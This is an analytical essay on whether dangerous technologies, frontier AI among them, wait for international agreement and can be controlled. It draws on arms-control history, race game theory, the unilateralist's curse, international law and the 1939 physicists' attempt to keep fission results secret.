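# Does dangerous technology wait for international agreement, and can it be controlled once it exists?

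## What the question asks

On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of artificial intelligence, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The same day, Chinese President Xi Jinping called on the two countries to coordinate more closely to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which took his remarks from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

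Their disagreement reflects an older one about dangerous technology in general. One view is that somebody will build such a technology whether or not states agree, and that nobody can take it back afterwards. The competing view is that coordination and governance can change when a technology arrives, who gets it and how they use it.

*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) traces attempts at control back to the twelfth century, when the Catholic Church tried to ban projectile weapons in wars among Christians. It also cites the Hague Convention of 1899, which prohibited poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons and bullets that expand in the body. Those rules concerned conduct in war. Trager writes that until nuclear weapons appeared, governments did not widely recognise a need to limit the spread of a technology in peacetime too, though he notes a few earlier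 examples, such as the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on the size of warships.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Claims that a technology "needs" a "consensus", or that it already "exists" and is beyond "control", may mean any of several things, and it is easy to defend a claim in one sense and then rely on it in another.

### Needed for what, and agreed by whom

The claim that agreement is needed can mean that developing a dangerous technology without it is illegal or wrong. A state that has joined a treaty against a weapon breaks the law if it builds that weapon. Even without a treaty, some people would call it wrong to build a technology that puts others at grave risk without their agreement, which is the usual complaint against such unilateral development.

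Saying that a technology needs international agreement can also be a claim about safety. Trager's example is lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human operator. If no rules bind them, states that fear one another may field such weapons before testing them properly. In this sense, agreement is needed to make the weapons safer, though states can field them without it.

The remaining meaning is factual: developers do in fact wait for agreement, and if none comes they do not build.

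Whether developers are required to wait for agreement is a separate question from whether they do wait. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the development of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. In England, people held back when the law did not require it. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on technologies that people delayed or abandoned, reports that the English left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they widely believed, wrongly, that Parliament had outlawed them. A developer's decision to go ahead therefore does not show that agreement was unnecessary for safety, or that the developer had any right to proceed. A good moral argument for consent is also not evidence that anyone will wait for it.

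"Consensus" can mean the agreement of all or nearly all states or, more loosely, agreement among enough of the right states to stop a technology. The looser meaning matters more in practice, because strict consensus is hard to get. Trager recounts that in December 2021, after eight years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, most nations favoured rules on developing and using them, yet governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion for the following year. The majority probably fell short of consensus in the looser sense too, since Trager thought it likely that some powerful states would not give these weapons up.

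A sufficient coalition is the smallest group of actors whose joint restraint would delay or stop the technology. Its size depends on who can build the technology. For a weapon that takes the resources of a large state, a handful of governments may be enough. Trager proposes something like this for autonomous weapons, modeled on nuclear arms. A few states would have authority to develop them and a reason to keep everyone else out, and the states that abstained would receive security guarantees. Custom DNA is a much harder case because the coalition would have to include nearly everyone. Most companies that print DNA sequences to order voluntarily screen their customers and check for known pathogens, but a malicious buyer can go to one that doesn't.

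The members of a coalition need not be states. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review essay on AI and international law, cites a count by Stanford's AI Index in which companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models of 2022. It also cites a United Nations advisory body that looked at prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that the seven G7 countries were party to all of them and more than a hundred countries were party to none. That is not consensus. The number of countries taking part cannot settle whether they form a sufficient coalition, but the G7 does not include China, one of the two leading AI powers.

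### Stages of existence

A technology comes into existence in stages, beginning with an idea. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a nuclear weapon with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but according to Maas they never got past the design stage.

Then someone proves that the idea works. How far this is from a working device varies a great deal between fields. A physicist can show that a chain reaction is possible years before anyone has a bomb. In biology the gap may close altogether: when Dutch researchers demonstrated in 2012 that the deadly H5N1 influenza virus could become far more contagious, using relatively common laboratory techniques, they did it by making such a virus. (The changes also made it less deadly, Trager notes.)

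A device that works in one laboratory is still some way from becoming an industry. Gene editing has become one, with laboratories around the world using CRISPR-Cas9 and some high schools teaching it. In the last stage, society depends on the technology, as many American cities depend on the car. Older East Coast cities took shape before the car, but West Coast cities grew largely around it, so a government that tried to withdraw it would first have to rebuild the places where people live.

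A technology can also move backward through these stages, from an industry to little more than a known idea. According to Verfassungsblog, electric cars held as large a share of the American market as their rivals in the 1900s, then nearly vanished because tastes changed and buyers came to see the combustion engine as more masculine and better suited to touring.

The claim "it is too late, the technology exists" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies which technology and what stage it has reached. The word "AI" covers both a large industry and systems more capable than any that exist, and the two are at different stages.

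### Kinds of control

The strongest form of control is prevention, where nobody builds the technology. A weaker form is delay, sometimes through a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research, production or use. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time.

States can also let a technology exist but limit its spread, which for weapons is called non-proliferation, or limit its use. The Hague rules of 1899 limited the use of certain weapons by law. During the Cold War, the United States used engineering instead: it developed Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon. Trager writes that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental launch by either side would have endangered both.

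Reversal means giving up a technology that already works. Verfassungsblog cites the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era, which ended because of treaties.

A government can reject one of these and practise another. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that on the day of Trump's speech, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which is a limit on use. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which is a limit on spread.

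The answer also depends on how strictly "controlled" is defined. Trager holds that bans on chemical and biological weapons have been useful even though states have violated them. A reader who takes "controlled" to mean that no violation ever occurs will call the same record a failure, and neither will be wrong about the facts.

A technology's absence does not by itself show that anyone controlled it. Weavers went some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. Bureaucratic infighting, rather than any treaty, held up India's nuclear weapons programme for a time. Maas, who collects these cases, warns that people can also overlook cases where control worked. They remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control, but largely forget the technologies that nobody built and later assume that these could never have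 worked.

### Out of the bottle

People usually describe the loss of control as a genie leaving its bottle. Trager uses the image too, writing of a "horse, genie, or devil" that nobody can send back once it has come. The image combines at least four different claims.

The claim that a technology cannot be controlled once it exists can mean that nobody can unlearn the knowledge behind it. Once scientists have published a result, or merely shown that it is possible, others know it is worth pursuing. This is true of almost every discovery, but knowing that something can work does not give people the ability to do it. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by practice and from colleagues and that written instructions do not fully convey. Such skill can die out with the people who have it, even if the published papers remain.

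A technology can also be uncontrollable in the sense that nobody can recall the copies, which applies to information such as software or the published genome of the smallpox virus. Trager distinguishes the software of an autonomous drone swarm, which spreads easily by copying, from the hardware, which may take the resources of a larger actor to build at that scale.

People also use the phrase to mean that rivals cannot trust each other to stop. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes and disputes the view that a pause in AI development might be feasible in principle but would not last, because the United States and China each fear falling behind. This claim is about the competitors much more than the technology. It can be true while the technology is still only an idea, before there is any knowledge or copy that could spread, and it could stop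 being true if the rivals found a way to check on each other.

The fourth claim is that users can no longer do without the technology. Cars are an example of this. No rival power forces people in Los Angeles to keep driving, and factories could stop making cars, but without cars many of them would have no way to get to work.

Nuclear weapons show that most states can lack a technology even when it is publicly known to work. That knowledge has been public since 1945, and no government can withdraw it. Yet Trager counts nine states with nuclear weapons where there might have been dozens, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Building a bomb takes materials and facilities that can't be copied like a computer file.

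### The Collingridge dilemma

Part of the question is when in this sequence to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty now known as the Collingridge dilemma. As Chesterman restates it, control would be easy in the early stages of an innovation, but nobody yet knows enough about the harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and difficult.

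The dilemma is that a technology becomes harder to change as its effects become clearer. Many effects appear only when large numbers of people use it, and by then firms have invested, workers have trained and other products rely on it. A government that waits for evidence may therefore get it only after changing course has become expensive. If it acts early, it has to guess. According to Chesterman, too little regulation may expose citizens to harm, while too much may limit innovation or drive it to another country.

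The dilemma is sharper for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and harmful or military uses, than for weapons. Weapons makers intend the harm, so at least the main danger of a bomb is clear before the first one exists. The harm from a dual-use technology may be a by-product that nobody planned. Trager's example is social media algorithms, which were designed to hold people's attention but may also have driven political polarisation.

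The dilemma's claim that control is easy early on also assumes that the authority has power over the developers. A government can close a laboratory on its own soil at the first experiment, but may have no power over a laboratory abroad doing the same work. Where several states can develop a technology, control may be difficult from the beginning, for a reason unrelated to investment or habit.

Collingridge wanted decisions that people can correct, which calls for flexible designs, small steps, widely shared authority, and quick learning at low cost. He did not conclude that society should forbid every new technology until its makers prove it safe. Trager puts more weight on anticipation. He wants standing international bodies to monitor emerging technologies, and he wants states to regulate the development of the most destructive ones before they exist. The two remedies suit different dangers,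 because trial and error works only when a society can survive and undo its errors.

### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to the atomic bomb, to edited embryos and to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date:

- Who had agreed to what before development began? Did the agreement take in every actor able to build the technology, and did developers wait for it?
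- What existed at each date: an idea, a proof that it works, a working device, or a capability that had already spread?
- What exactly did anyone control? It might be the research, a scarce material, the finished product, the number of states that have it, or only its use.
- How long did the control last?
- Why did it hold or fail? Could the parties verify that the others were keeping their word, and would the outcome have been much the same if nobody had agreed to anything?

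## The arguments for and against waiting for agreement

People who expect dangerous technology to arrive with or without agreement often begin with the history of invention. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the parts of an invention, somebody will probably put them together, and that it matters little who. If they were right, a scientist who suppresses a dangerous result only delays it until a colleague finds it too.

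However, their list contains only things that people invented, so it does not show how many possible inventions were never made, or were made only after a very long delay, like the flying shuttle. Many of the entries also needed only one person with a notebook or a workshop. Two people discovering the same principle is weak evidence that two governments will each decide to spend billions on the same device.

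The economist Robert Heilbroner argued more broadly, in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), that technology develops in a largely fixed order because each stage needs the knowledge and materials of the one before. A society cannot build nuclear power stations, for example, until it has mastered electricity. This is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies adapt to it. Heilbroner limited it to the period in which capitalism had set technical change loose but the institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. On his account, determinism could become less true as those institutions improved.

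John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb, was more pessimistic about prohibition. In "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), he argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate, so a ban on the dangerous ones would have to stop much of science. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He expected climate control, for example, to entangle the affairs of nations even more thoroughly than nuclear weapons had. He still thought that people could survive without a ban, by using judgment from day to day and changing their political institutions.

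The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes what he calls the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a delay of a century. It also leaves open whether development efforts could cease and whether people would use every capability they obtained. Someone who accepts it may still care a great deal about the order in which technologies arrive, since it is better to have a vaccine before an engineered disease than after.

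### The race as a game

None of these arguments explains why a government that knew of a danger would go ahead anyway. The usual explanation is that it fears a rival will build the technology first. Game theory can make this explanation more precise. Suppose two states each decide whether to build a dangerous technology or wait, and neither sees the other's choice in time to respond. The table gives two versions of this situation. Each pair of numbers lists a state's own payoff first and its rival's second, and higher is better.

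| What the state and its rival do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| The state builds, the rival waits | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| The state waits, the rival builds | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both build | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building the technology, whatever its rival does. Building gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. A promise to wait does not help by itself, because each state gains by breaking it.

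The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. In this game, a state does better by waiting if its rival waits (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and by building if its rival builds (2 rather than 1). If a state puts the chance that its rival will wait at *q*, waiting is worth 1 + 3*q* on average and building is worth 2 + *q*, so it should wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait. Two states that would both prefer restraint can still end up building because each doubts the other.

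Verification can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose two states agree to wait, and inspectors have a 75% chance of catching a secret programme early enough for the other state to start its own. A state that cheats still gets 4 if the inspectors miss it, but only 2 if they catch it in time, because both states then build. Cheating now yields 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. With these payoffs, cheating yields less than keeping the agreement whenever the chance of detection is above 50%.

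States still need some trust. A state that waits while its rival cheats can now expect 1.75 instead of 1, but it would get 2 by building from the start. A state that is sure its rival will cheat should therefore still build, while one that puts the chance of an honest rival above one in three does better by waiting. These results depend on how quickly inspectors detect cheating. If the first state to finish gains a lead that nobody can close, catching a cheater a month before it finishes is of little use.

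Even without inspectors, states may be in a stag hunt if the technology endangers its owner. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, shows this with small games about AI. In her basic arms race, a player who builds weapons loses one unit, and a player who alone has them takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. If that chance is 50%, a lone builder loses one unit on average, while players who both hold back lose nothing. Each player then does best by copying the other.

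With her payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never the better choice when it is above 90%. Grace warns that she made the numbers up, and human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of a research programme, so these thresholds are no guide to policy. The games do show that the players' beliefs about the danger help to decide which game they are in. If one government thinks the technology is safe for its owner and its rival is more afraid of it, the first may see a prisoner's dilemma while the rival sees a stag hunt. The rival then has good reason to expect the first to build.

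Grace also describes a model in which a state should slow down even though its rival is racing. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, half of one side's safety work also benefits the other, and an AI system built without enough safety has a 7% chance of causing catastrophe. If the rival puts all its effort into speed, the state does best to put all of its own into safety, because making the likely winner's system safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Other plausible numbers give the opposite result. The model is therefore weak evidence for slowing down, but it does undercut the assumption that a state must always race when its rival does.

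### One builder is enough

Even actors who are not rivals may fail to hold back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good, and any of whom can carry out a project alone. The members disagree only about how much good the project would do. If it would in fact do harm, the member most likely to go ahead is the one who has overestimated its value the most. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who has overvalued the item.

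If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten actors and a 5% chance each, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty actors it is 92%. To reduce the risk for a group of ten to 5%, each actor's chance of going ahead would have to be around 0.5%.

The formula holds only if the actors make their mistakes independently. But ten governments that read the same studies and consult the same experts will tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten always made the same judgment, the chance that any of them went ahead would be 5%, the same as for a single actor. Real cases presumably fall between 5% and 40%.

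Bostrom and colleagues give the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one historical example. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and it made no difference that everyone else had held back, whatever their reasons.

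To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such a situation should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, or defer to an existing institution. Even without communicating, they can demand stronger evidence of benefit before acting. In one version of the model, which measures value in units of the typical error, two actors should each go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

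The obvious objection to waiting for agreement is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this as an admission that the historical record is against them, but they did not go that far. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone.

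The objection is weaker for technologies whose damage is irreversible. The curse supports the pessimists' view that developers will not wait. When many actors can build something and no institution binds them, good intentions will not stop all of them from building it.

### Where people have held back

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the dispute over technological determinism in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul had treated technology as an autonomous force that carries people along. Later scholars, known as social constructivists, studied in detail how people developed things like the bicycle. They found dead ends, competing visions and human decisions, and many dismissed determinism altogether. Dafoe thinks this went too far, because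 close study can explain why the bicycle looks as it does but is poorly suited to explaining why transport has kept getting faster over the centuries.

Dafoe himself sees competition as the driving force. He recalls a saying that technology merely opens a door, and adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group that adopts a useful technology gains an advantage, and others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This is a good argument for expecting some technologies to spread, but it holds only if the advantage is large enough to threaten those who abstain and the competitors cannot restrain one another.

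People who believe a technology is inevitable may make it so by giving up on alternatives. Dotson (2015) describes technological determinism as having an antidemocratic slant and looks at how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. A company that says it has no choice may be describing real competitive pressure or excusing a decision it would have made anyway.

Grace uses examples to argue that restraint is ordinary. According to her, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Minor obstacles can also slow a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939.

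She also doubts that coordination requires a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. Other shared behaviour comes from stigma, or from governments with similar interests passing similar laws. If countries held back separately for reasons like these, they could get the same result as consensus without negotiating. This restraint should be most stable where each country would hold back even if the others did not, but according to the race argument, countries would not do that with powerful weapons.

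Grace co-founded the research group AI Impacts, which has looked for technologies that people declined to pursue despite large incentives. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

One form of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has done it. Before 2006, a taboo kept scientists to one or two papers a year on the subject. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist who edited a climate journal, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than fifty papers a year.

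Outdoor research remained much harder. Most climate scientists opposed the technique, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against particular projects. AI Impacts found in March 2023 that scientists had tried to run two outdoor experiments of this type since 2010 and that neither had gone ahead. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) mentions a handful of small outdoor experiments, but it covers geoengineering in general, not just this technique. In that article, the climate scientist Katharine Ricke says the public's anxiety about such experiments is well founded and concerns what they might lead to next.

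Scientists and activists did not need a treaty, because large countries were unwilling to alter the climate without experiments, and a small number of people could block the experiments. On the other hand, according to AI Impacts, a large country could expect to gain only about $10 billion a year by acting, a tiny share of the benefit to the world. Each country therefore had much less reason to act than the headline figure suggests.

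Nuclear power was already an industry when opposition to it grew. Italy banned it, and in the United States safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. The opposition also slowed the technology's development. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of a plant by a constant fraction. When construction slowed, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. But France went on building reactors, so some countries refused a technology that others kept.

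In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, yet nobody ran one until regulators had already approved several vaccines. The group attributes much of this delay to the incentives of ethics committees and regulators, who take the blame if they approve a trial that goes wrong and get little credit for one that goes well. Challenge trials were allowed but rare, with at least sixty worldwide between 1970 and 2018.

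The way AI Impacts selected these cases can find examples of restraint but cannot show how common restraint is. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers searched for possible instances of resistance and then chose a promising one to study. Nobody counted the cases where people had the same worries and went ahead. The other candidates on the group's list, including airships and fracking, remain uninvestigated.

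It is also unclear how tempted anyone was to pursue these technologies. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt the cases, because society would have gained a great deal, but any particular company or government may not have been able to capture the gains. For example, Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. None of the three technologies would have given a state a decisive military advantage. The cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable, but they provide little evidence about whether states build what they think they need to survive.

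### What time can teach

Waiting loses time, but it may also produce information. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model how a regulator should control a firm when nobody yet knows whether its technology is beneficial or harmful. They distinguish learning by doing, in which the firm scales up the technology and observes the effects, from learning by waiting, in which it keeps the scale fixed and new evidence emerges over time, such as a side effect that takes years to appear.

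In the model, learning by doing is risky because the firm can't scale the technology back down. Learning by waiting is safer but delays the benefits. A simple example, separate from the model, shows why restraint has value when a technology can't be undone. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good, worth 10 a year, or bad, worth −8 a year. The example covers two years, and everyone will know at the end of the first which kind it is.

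- If society adopts it at once and cannot withdraw it, the expected gain is 1 a year, or 2 in total.
- If society waits a year and adopts it only if it is good, the expected gain is 5.
- If society could withdraw a bad technology after a year, adopting it at once would be worth 6 (1 in the first year and 5 in the second), and waiting would be a mistake.

Adopting the technology immediately looks worthwhile on its own because the expected value is positive, but it gives up the chance to reject the technology later. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". It exists here only because adoption is irreversible and waiting provides new information.

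Now suppose people can learn whether the technology is bad only by using it. Waiting a year would then be worth just 1. A trial at a tenth of full scale that reveals the answer would be worth 4.7, even after accounting for society being stuck with the trial if the technology turns out to be bad. A ban on all use would prevent the learning that could justify lifting it. Something like this happened with geoengineering, where opponents cited the lack of evidence on safety while blocking experiments that might have supplied it.

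Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence arrives. The firm may not exceed the cap, and pays nothing if it stays below. The firm in their model knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to gamble, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If even such a firm goes slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, and the regulator should let it.

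They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know exactly what the firm has learned or how much the firm likes risk. They also prove that it is the only policy with that guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will never later have reason to replace it. Deadlines and promises are often not time-consistent, because a regulator that has threatened to shut a technology down in five years may no longer want to when the time comes.

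Slower scaling can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo's results still hold in an extension where a harmful technology may become beneficial over time, through safety research or new laws, and where this is harder to achieve at large scale. A regulator cannot work out from this how strict the limit should be today, and Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight.

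The model has one regulator and one firm, with no second country that might ignore the limit. If a rival scales up the same technology anyway, a state that holds back may still suffer the harm and lose the option value of its restraint. The model therefore gives states a reason to want a shared speed limit, but it doesn't show how they could agree on one or enforce it.

### What international law requires

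No general rule of international law requires a state to obtain the consensus of other states before it develops a dangerous technology. States can bind themselves by treaty to require that consensus or to ban a technology outright.

The starting point is the Lotus principle, that states may do what no rule forbids. It comes from a case about a French steamer, the *Lotus*, which collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926. Eight Turkish nationals died, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. France argued that Turkey needed to point to a rule that allowed the prosecution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey, holding that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Some now consider the principle too crude. In 2010 Judge Bruno Simma of the International Court of Justice, the successor court, criticised it as outdated.

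The International Court applied a similar idea to weapons in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It found no rules limiting a sovereign state's level of armaments except those the state had accepted, by treaty or otherwise. A neighbour's alarm at a new weapon therefore does not alone make the weapon illegal.

States have a duty to prevent serious harm across their borders. Its best-known source is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which dealt with fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, where clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Later courts have developed this into a general duty of due diligence, or reasonable care. For instance, a state must assess the risks of a hazardous project and, in many cases, warn and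 consult the countries that the project may affect.

A duty to consult is weaker than a duty to obtain consent. In the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees for hydroelectric power, and claimed that France needed its agreement first. The tribunal held that France had to negotiate in good faith and take Spain's interests into account, but that Spain had no veto. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, took the same approach in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities. Under these, if consultations fail, the state where the activity takes place may still authorise it, but must consider the interests of the states likely to be affected.

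The precautionary principle fits new technology more closely, because it applies before anyone has proved that harm will occur. Under the version that states adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this has become a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

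Druzin and colleagues' argument goes beyond settled law, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Even if courts accepted the argument in full, a state could meet its duty to regulate development on its territory by adopting strict national rules, then continue developing the technology without waiting for others to agree.

States can write rules requiring prior consent when they want them. Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, an exporter generally needs the importing country's agreement before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment there. This rule requires consent only from the importing country and binds only the protocol's parties, so it is far narrower than a requirement of world consensus.

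### Whose consent should count

The strongest moral reason for the law to demand more is that when a developer puts other people's lives at risk, the decision belongs partly to those people. They may gain little from the technology and have no vote in the country that builds it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which three actors can carry out a project. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. A vote among the three would approve the project, but it is hard to see why being able to impose a risk should give someone the right to decide on it.

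Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to build the technology also favours those who wanted it all along. Some states may lack the technology precisely because they judged it too dangerous to develop, and they would have no say.

If everyone must consent, any one party can block a good project, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. By the same arithmetic, if each of the 193 members of the United Nations had just a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial technology, and they judged independently, at least one would reject it about 86% of the time. A state might also withhold consent until it wins an unrelated concession. The UN Security Council veto is a milder example because only five countries hold it. Their national interests have often shaped how they use it.

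People do not consent to delay either. Someone who dies of an infection while a vaccine waits for approval has been harmed by other people's caution. AI Impacts' estimates for Covid-19 challenge trials indicate the possible scale of this harm and how uncertain it is. AI Impacts writes in one place of "many thousands" of lives, while the table in its list of cases gives a figure between 100,000 and a million.

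The harm done by delay is a good reason not to require worldwide agreement on every new medicine or power station. It is a weaker reason when a technology could kill people everywhere and nobody could withdraw it. Some people will die during a delay, but it can end when better evidence arrives, and those still alive can then have the benefits. A global catastrophe might leave nobody to benefit from the earlier start. The case for prior agreement is therefore strongest for risks that are both global and irreversible, though even then a large majority may be a better standard than unanimity.

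Even a majority vote works only if the losers respect it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each carry out a geoengineering project affecting the whole world. Four agree to accept the result of a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. It seems unfair to let the fifth influence a decision it will not obey, and excluding it may encourage others to comply. But exclusion from the vote would not stop it from altering the climate. The other four would need some means of pressure to stop it, such as control over a material it cannot do without.

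## The atomic bomb and the failure of international control, 1939 to 1955

The atomic bomb depends on uranium, and in 1946 diplomats tried to build a system of international control around that material. The first people to attempt control were physicists, who had no power over mines or governments and could withhold only information.

### Physicists and fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, began to wonder in 1933 whether an atomic nucleus struck by one neutron might release two. Those two could strike other nuclei, starting a chain reaction that might release enormous energy. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep this work away from weapons makers. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous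 results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible if each split, or fission, released enough neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the danger was real.

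On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and on 16 March Joliot's group announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* that day, one day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to accept a majority vote, and Fermi asked the journal to hold the papers back.

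The crucial number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that the secret could be kept.

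Joliot's French group refused, cabling that the proposal for secrecy was "very reasonable but comes too late". Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed for work on nuclear power. They also expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A bomb seemed remote to them because physicists then thought one would need tons of natural uranium. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had found the neutrons, so the secret appeared to be out.

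On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted a British physicist to warn his government. It also prompted German scientists to write to two ministries, and it may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. Officially supported research followed in Britain and Germany.

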